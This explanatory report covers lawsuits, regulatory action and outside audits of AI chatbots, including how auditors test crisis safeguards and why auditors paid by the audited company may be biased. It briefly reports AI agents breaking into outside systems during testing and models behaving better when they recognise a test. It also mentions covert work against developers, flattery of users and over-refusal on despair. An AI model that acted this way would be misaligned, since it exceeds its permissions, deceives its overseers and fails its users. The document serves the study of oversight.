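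OpenAI's admission about long conversations, published on the day the Raines sued, supports part of their account. But in that statement OpenAI didn't concede that the weakness caused Adam's death or was a legal defect.

On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 other ChatGPT cases. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Coordination spares families from fighting separately over the same documents and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings. But the order also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over, and barred further disputes over the pleadings in the meantime.

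In July 2026 that judge was still planning how to proceed. Lawyers said the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October.

| | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Raine v. OpenAI |
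|---|---|---|
| Alleged | The app's design made Sewell dependent and led to his death | ChatGPT's design made Adam dependent and led to his death |
| Admitted | No liability, according to the settlement filings | OpenAI has said publicly that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| Decided by a court | Most claims could proceed if the alleged facts were true | The case should run together with similar ones |
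| Status | Settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms | Awaiting trial, with the judge planning the joint proceedings in July 2026 |

Coordinating lawsuits doesn't bring every dispute before one judge. In one case, a ChatGPT user killed his mother and then himself, leading to a state suit over her death and a federal suit over his. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case continued. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about his conversations with ChatGPT.

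### Federal and state enforcement

A consumer-protection agency doesn't have to wait for a family to sue, and it usually doesn't have to prove that a product caused a particular death. Federal law treats a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. For example, if OpenAI promised not to optimise for the time users spend on its products while its staff were optimising for it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could call the promise deceptive without measuring the effect on users' loneliness.

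In September 2025 the FTC used its power to demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Snapchat and Character.AI to explain how they make money from user engagement, including through subscriptions and in-app purchases. It also asked how they test for harm after release and what evidence supports their public statements about safety (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026, *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*). The answers could include the targets, trial results and usage data that outsiders lack. But an inquiry doesn't require a company to change anything, and the public may see only what the agency chooses to publish.

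In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence, but it isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

In a 2025 letter, 42 attorneys general warned AI developers that sycophantic and delusional replies may break existing consumer-protection and children's privacy laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that they called such replies "dark patterns". California law uses that term for interfaces that substantially impair a user's ability to choose, such as a website that hides its cancel button. If courts accept that flattery can have the same effect, states could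 act against it without a new law. However, the letter states only the officials' view and does not bind judges.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's November suit instead alleges that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable that OpenAI's agents would break into outside computer systems during testing (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A state has more money and staff than a bereaved family and can seek changes for every user, but its attorney general chooses which companies to pursue and when to settle.

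### What the social media cases suggest

Lawsuits over social media began earlier and give some idea of what people suing over chatbots can expect. Thousands of suits allege that Instagram, YouTube and other platforms harmed children's mental health. In California, a judge selects a few for bellwether trials, which test the arguments and help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles ruled that the platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims to proceed. In November 2025 she refused to end the cases without a trial, as Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. Meta raised Section 230 again before trial, and Kuhl wrote in her *Minute Order* (2026) that it was essentially re-arguing points she had already decided. The first trial began in January 2026, more than two years after the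 2023 ruling.

Four companies had faced that trial, but two settled just before it, leaving Meta and YouTube. Snap reached a confidential agreement with the claimant, a woman identified as K.G.M., on January 20. TikTok agreed to settle a week later, hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). A trial can reveal information by putting a company's engagement research and the staff who ordered it in front of a jury, but that prospect also gives the company a strong reason to settle first.

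The evidence can also matter before a trial. In a separate federal case, several states accuse Meta of intentionally designing its products to be addictive. To avoid a trial, Meta had to argue from evidence and could no longer rely only on the wording of the complaint. The judge mostly rejected its arguments and scheduled an advisory jury for August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Internal research is especially useful for deciding whether a company acted intentionally.

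Claimants who win access to that research must still prove that the product caused their harm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that in September 2026, before the next trials in Los Angeles, the companies and the teenagers suing them disagreed over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A chatbot company could use a claimant's family history in a similar way, and people who know this may decide not to sue.

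Some claimants never get that far. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against the platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Schools might say that they bear some of the cost when pupils can't sleep or concentrate, but the companies won't have to pay it unless a court accepts the schools' right to bring a claim.

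### Liability or rules set in advance?

Lawsuits can do some things better than regulators. They can compensate a family for its loss, whereas a fine normally goes to the government. They also give claimants a legal right to internal documents, even if officials have no interest in the case. Gordon-Tapiero argues that broad doctrines such as product liability and unjust enrichment let courts adapt to new technology faster than detailed regulations can. Garcia's case supports this. Florida had no rule about chatbots that claim to be human, but its general ban on deception was enough for her claim to proceed.

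That flexibility makes the law harder to follow. An engineer deciding how much weight to give users' ratings can't look up how much flattery makes a product defective. A jury may decide years later, and another jury may disagree. A rule written in advance sets the same requirement for every company and can prevent the first injury, but a bad rule will apply to every product until someone changes it.

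Court cases also move more slowly than AI products change. OpenAI retired GPT-4o ten days after the San Francisco court paused the Raines' case about it. A verdict against OpenAI could still compensate the family and deter similar choices, but it couldn't protect the people who had used the model in the meantime.

Lawsuits can make companies too cautious as well as too careless. A company might pay heavily for one death that followed a conversation about despair but earn nothing extra for the people such conversations helped. It could be legally safest for the company to make its chatbot refuse to discuss despair at all, including with people who have nobody else to tell. Rules set in advance can create the same incentive, but lawmakers can at least consult those users first.

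Lawsuits are a valuable remedy for severe injuries that are documented in detail. Public agencies are better placed to act on modest harms spread across millions of people, but they still need evidence that a practice is unfair or deceptive.

Advance rules can also make lawsuits easier to win. Garcia argued that some of the chats broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness, and Conway let this claim proceed too. Some chatbot laws also create their own right to sue, as the California law named after Adam Raine does. If the law required a safeguard, a parent would no longer have to persuade a jury that a careful company would have added it. The parent would still have to find out whether the safeguard was working when the child was harmed, and the company usually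 holds that record.

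## How is an AI product audited by outsiders?

An auditor can examine a company's records before anyone is harmed, if the company or the law allows it. In a full audit, the auditor settles the scope and standard, gets access, tests the product, examines internal records and interviews staff. The company then gets a chance to correct errors, the auditor publishes the findings, and someone checks the company's fixes.

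### Scope and access

The auditor needs to know what to examine and what counts as passing. Brundage and colleagues would have audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and harm from how people and AI interact. They put addiction, emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and facilitating self-harm in the last group. They found that companies' own safety policies only partly cover that group, and California's SB 53 and a similar New York law leave it out. An auditor who checked a company only against those two laws might never look at its crisis safeguard.

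An audit's scope can also be too narrow because the auditor examines whatever is easiest to see. A company may run a well-behaved flagship chatbot alongside a riskier version built for one customer. A favorable report on the flagship would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a judgment of the whole company.

Vague standards make a product hard to audit. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, proposes building audits around specific claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. Evaluators can test "every user who states an intention to die receives a crisis referral," but not "we care about vulnerable users." Companies seldom make claims that specific. Some safety properties are also much harder to define than a crisis referral. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled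 methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and worries that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science.

An auditor's access ranges from what any customer has to almost everything the company knows. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends messages and reads the replies. *White-box* access includes the model's internal workings, and *grey-box* access falls in between. The company usually decides how much to allow. If it can watch the tests, it can learn to pass them without improving anything else. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments that protect the company's secrets from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

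### Tests, records and interviews

The auditor has to test the product that people use. Cantor and colleagues found, using questions about suicide, that a company's models can be much safer in its own app than through the API it offers to other businesses. An auditor would need to test both to avoid underestimating the app's protections or missing the danger to other companies' customers.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, so tests have to resemble ordinary use, and designing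 them takes skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed the need for expert evaluators and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Auditors can use a company's records to check whether it follows its own rules. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Existing documents have an advantage over answers and interviews because staff usually wrote them without an auditor in mind. But if the company picks which documents to hand over, it can leave out the awkward ones. An auditor can reduce this risk by taking a complete list of the past year's releases, choosing ten at random and asking for the test results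 and sign-offs for each. If the company can't find the sign-off for three of them, that is evidence that its controls are unreliable.

Interviews can reveal concerns that may never reach the formal record, such as those that OpenAI staff reportedly shared on Slack before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. But employees can misremember or fear for their jobs, and an auditor may be unable to use what they say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back testimony that no document supports.

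### Corrections, publication and repairs

Auditors make mistakes, so Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. But a company may describe a conclusion it dislikes as an error, and it has even more influence if it can block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after considering its comments. Readers still cannot tell whether the possibility of a veto made the reviewers write more cautiously.

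A published report usually contains less than the auditor knows. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose before it wrote the public report. Companies may share more on these terms, but they can also withhold embarrassing information as well as trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

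Auditors should report some findings to the company before making them public. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, separates security vulnerabilities, which criminals could exploit, from behavioural flaws, which include threats to users' wellbeing. Transluce generally tells developers about security vulnerabilities before it publishes them. There is less reason to delay publishing the finding that a chatbot flatters people, since its users may be better off knowing.

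The auditor should then check what the company changed. METR (2026) published both its original review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated one that accounted for planned revisions, and promised another review if the final revisions materially affected its opinions. When the change is to a chatbot rather than a document, the auditor needs new test conversations that the company hasn't seen, because a company can fix the chatbot's responses to the exact messages that failed without fixing its responses to similar ones.

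### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. It isn't a rating of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a safeguard is terrible. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon after January 2026.

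| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access, with filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
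| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all important systems; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an evasion method unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

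For a crisis safeguard, a level 1 auditor would test the chatbot, read the company's policy and largely accept its word that staff follow the policy. At level 2, the auditor would also confirm that users get the model that was tested, repeat some of the company's tests and look for releases that went ahead despite poor results. A level 3 auditor would watch important changes as the company made them. Level 4 is meant to catch deliberate deception, such as a hidden system running without the safeguards.

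Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 at least very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. One reason is that ruling out secret training requires a reliable account of how the company uses its computing power, which is hard to get. Level 4 would also require records that the company can't alter unnoticed and ways to verify the hardware itself. The organisations needed for these audits are also missing. Level 3 needs several accredited auditors working for years, paid by someone other than the audited company, and level 4 would probably need government involvement.

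A level 2 audit should be enough to establish whether a crisis referral works, because the auditor can test it directly. It is harder to establish whether a company is optimising for engagement. A level 2 auditor could find careless record-keeping but might miss a deliberate effort to hide that goal. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and a company that earns more when people keep talking to its product has such an incentive.

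### Auditing a crisis safeguard

Suppose a chatbot must give the 988 crisis line to every user in the United States who expresses suicidal intent. An auditor runs 300 independent test conversations, and the chatbot gives the referral in all of them.

If the safeguard really fails in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If an AI product fails to give a referral in 1% of risky conversations, an auditor who runs 300 independent tests has about a 4.9% chance of seeing no failures, so roughly one such audit in twenty would miss the problem. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Among one million risky conversations, up to about 10,000 could still end without a referral, though the true number could be zero. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, or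 100 conversations in a million, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

A language model can play the user in 300 conversations at modest cost, but a person or a program still has to judge the replies. If the judge notices only 80% of failures, then finding none in 300 conversations is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1.2%. The auditor should also test harmless conversations, because a chatbot that recommended a crisis line to everyone would pass a test that only included users in crisis.

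The calculation requires 300 independent conversations. An auditor might instead write 15 scenarios and reword each one 20 times. If the safeguard treats every version of a scenario alike, the auditor has only 15 independent results, and even a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%. Such an audit can miss real failures. For example, an auditor of ChatGPT Health whose scenarios never included normal test results in a patient's message would have missed the failure that Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

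Long conversations weaken the conclusion further. Suppose that 100,000 of the million risky conversations run to hundreds of messages, and that the safeguard misses 20% of these but never fails in short ones. It then fails 20,000 times, twice the limit the auditor reported. If all 300 tests were short, the auditor would see no failures. If the tests included long conversations in proportion, 30 would be long, and at least one of those would almost certainly fail. But a safeguard that passed all 30 could still fail in about 10% of long conversations. The auditor would need about 300 long tests to set the same 1% limit for them.

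The test users may also differ from real ones. Professional testers tend to state an intention clearly, while people in distress may hint at it, joke about it, misspell it or write in another language. If 200,000 of the million conversations contain only indirect signs and the safeguard misses 15% of those, it misses 30,000 conversations of a kind the tests never included. Real conversations would make better test material if the company can protect users' privacy. But if the auditor draws them only from conversations that the company's own detector flagged, the sample will leave out the ones the detector missed.

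When the company updates its model, the 300 results still describe the old version, and they support a conclusion about the new one only if nothing relevant has changed. A new system prompt, a change to memory or a looser filter can also alter the replies, even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. For a crisis safeguard, the auditor could repeat automated tests at every update, and hold interviews and review documents only for larger changes.

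### Auditing engagement

Auditors can use transcripts to check whether a chatbot refers people in crisis to help, but transcripts are not enough to establish why it flatters people or keeps them talking. For example, to test OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent, an auditor would need four kinds of internal evidence.

The auditor would need product-test results for the versions the company rejected as well as those it released, and the reasons for each choice. Suppose a company had to choose 20 times in a year between a version that expert graders preferred and one that brought more users back the next day. If it chose the second version 16 times, the auditor should ask why. The pattern wouldn't prove that the company put return visits first, because the chosen versions may have been better at mathematics. Launch records and interviews with the people who made the decisions could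 help explain it.

**Reward signals.** A company can truthfully say that it never rewards long conversations while rewarding something that tends to produce them, such as users' approval. The auditor would therefore need to know every reward signal and its weight. The auditor could then rescore a sample of old replies without the approval signal to see whether approval carried enough weight to tip the result toward flattery, as it could in the earlier example of the furniture maker.

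**Retention targets** can appear in memos, on managers' dashboards and in the goals that decide bonuses. OpenAI's reported goal for daily active users is an example. Such a goal doesn't contradict a promise about time spent, and a company could meet it by improving the product. The auditor would have to ask what staff changed to meet the goal, and whether anyone rejected a change that would have helped meet it because it was bad for users.

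**Effects on heavy users.** An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of users talk to a chatbot for hours every day, and a new version lowers their wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations without affecting anyone else. Average wellbeing falls by only 0.003 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. To test whether the chatbot causes the harm, the company could randomly assign consenting heavy users to either the new version or a less flattering one, and let the auditor compare the two groups months later.

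Companies have reasonable objections to handing over this evidence, because training weights and product tests are among their most valuable trade secrets, and no more people than necessary should read users' most intimate conversations. An auditor could often work on the company's premises with totals and coded records, and read individual conversations only with consent.

Even with complete access, an auditor needs a standard to judge a company against. An auditor can verify a factual claim, such as that session length plays no part in launch decisions. But there is no agreement on how much weight a company may give to users' approval, or on how to tell a useful daily habit from a harmful one. An auditor can therefore report what a company optimises for and what happened to its heaviest users, but has no agreed basis for passing or failing it.

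### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies committed to *embedded assessments*, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These agreements are voluntary, and their terms vary widely.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), sets out the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance,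 such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

On November 5, METR published its first large assessment under close access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

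METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas its announcement three weeks earlier had described only narrow categories. The work began in August, before that October announcement, which may explain the difference.

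With this access, METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a company publishes only its own report, readers have no such second opinion to compare it with.

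On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can give the company time to fix a dangerous flaw, but it can also leave users relying on the product without knowing about the flaw.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
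|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to game the reward | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
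| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Transluce has a similar right and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

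Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists significant restrictions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them even if the public doesn't. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

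Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Both points seem right. OpenAI agreed to let credible outsiders examine its training when no law forced it to, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by the research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months, but the pilots last only six weeks or four months.

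OpenAI's four agreements deal mainly with models that might deceive or escape control, the concern behind much of the pressure on AI companies in 2026. None is aimed at crisis referrals, emotional dependence or the effects of heavy use. But Apollo will examine training data and records to find out whether OpenAI's training rewards models for undermining their developers, and an auditor with similar access could check whether it rewards them for flattering users.

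## Can an auditor paid by the company be independent?

METR and Transluce took no payment for their latest work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund outside assessment of AI. If laws require annual audits of many companies, donations are unlikely to cover the cost. Most industries use an *auditee-pays model*, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The company can also switch auditors the following year.

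### How payment can bias honest auditors

An auditor can favour a client without lying. Suppose a chatbot fails to give a crisis referral in 4% of the conversations that need one, and the standard allows 3%. If ten honest auditors tested it, some would count "talk to someone you trust" as a referral and others wouldn't, so two would report a rate under 3% and eight would report a rate over it. If an outsider picked the auditor at random, the chatbot would have a 20% chance of passing. But if the company asks all ten about their methods first, it can hire one of the lenient two and pass every year. The lenient auditors then take business from the strict ones.

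The company can also use the contract to keep awkward subjects out of the audit, such as what its chatbot tells people who try to leave.

The hope of keeping a client also affects an auditor's independence. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five more years, for a total of $1 million. If a critical report brings a 50% chance of losing the client, publishing it costs the firm $500,000 on average. If the firm also sells the developer consulting that earns another $600,000 a year over the same period, the expected loss rises to $2 million. Even if nobody at the developer mentions this money, the auditor may sincerely come to interpret ambiguous evidence in the client's favor.

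However, some companies will pay for a strict auditor, because an audit by one known for leniency would do little to convince sceptical customers.

AI evaluators who take no money from a company can still depend on it for access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may implicitly pressure them to avoid findings that could lead the company to deny them that access.

### The Gujarat trial

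In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its auditors, who visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in its air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

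The court that created the scheme had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

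The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the others kept hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
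3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure is unlikely to attract attention.

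| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that repeat checks put at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors found compliance than repeat checks did, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some auditors evidently went on shading their figures.

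Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants they were assigned to than at plants that hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Changing the incentives in Gujarat was enough to change what auditors reported, although some earlier researchers had argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

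Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

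A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had records of violations.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the colleges might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

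### What carries over to AI

A developer that hires its own auditor has the same reason as a factory to prefer a lenient one. But Gujarat's reform relied on pollution readings that a second team could repeat at the same pipe a week later, using the same procedure.

If a developer keeps a copy of the version of a crisis safeguard that the first auditor tested, a second auditor can check the result by running new conversations on it. Suppose the first auditor reports no failures in 300 conversations, and the second finds 15 in another 300. If the safeguard fails 5% of the time, the first auditor had less than one chance in a million of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests. An inspector would still have to compare the two sets of conversations before accusing anyone of dishonesty, because the second auditor may have written harder ones.

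Auditors have to use judgement to decide whether a developer gives users' approval too much weight, so a second auditor can't simply remeasure it. Another team could read the same launch records and honestly disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians sometimes did about ChatGPT's replies. If auditors were paid more for matching a second opinion, they would have a reason to guess what the other team would write. A repeat review would work better for factual questions, such as whether the first auditor opened the relevant files and reported the evidence against its conclusion.

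Planted faults could help test auditors when repeating their measurements wouldn't. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to change something at random and see whether the auditor reports it. For AI, an inspector could arrange for a test copy of a chatbot to withhold crisis referrals under certain conditions, or for one launch file to lack a required sign-off. Auditors who repeatedly missed such faults would be careless or too willing to trust the company. The test would measure their diligence without exposing real users to the faults, but only for the kinds of fault the inspector had thought of.

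Random assignment is also harder with so few auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of advanced AI employ only a few hundred full-time specialists. Many of these organisations cover a single subject, so random assignment could send experts on biological weapons to examine a companion chatbot. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

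The pattern of the pollution cuts also suggests that an honest report on a chatbot's flattery may change little if no law penalises flattery.

### Enron and the credit-rating agencies

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while also selling it consulting services. The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The act also set up a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors.

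Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea, and companies kept hiring and paying their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Congress had put auditors under a supervisor but left their conflict of interest in place, and an AI law could copy that compromise more easily than the whole Gujarat package.

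Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued debt usually paid for its rating. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of one agency, where an internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had staff who could rate the debt more accurately than its published ratings did.

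The second study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. One would expect this if the payments influenced the ratings, though the companies that brought in more business may have differed in other ways.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings in advance. Paying in advance makes it harder for a company to approach several agencies and pay only for the rating it likes. But the company can still withhold a report it dislikes, unless it must also disclose every audit it commissions.

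### New York City's hiring audits

Some employers in New York City appear to have hidden audits in this way. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, since July 2023 employers there may screen applicants with certain automated tools only if the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants. The auditor must be independent, but the employer hires it.

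The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Federal officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites in autumn 2023 for the documents the law requires. They found audits on 18 sites and notices on 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in a hiring decision, and employers judge this for themselves. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

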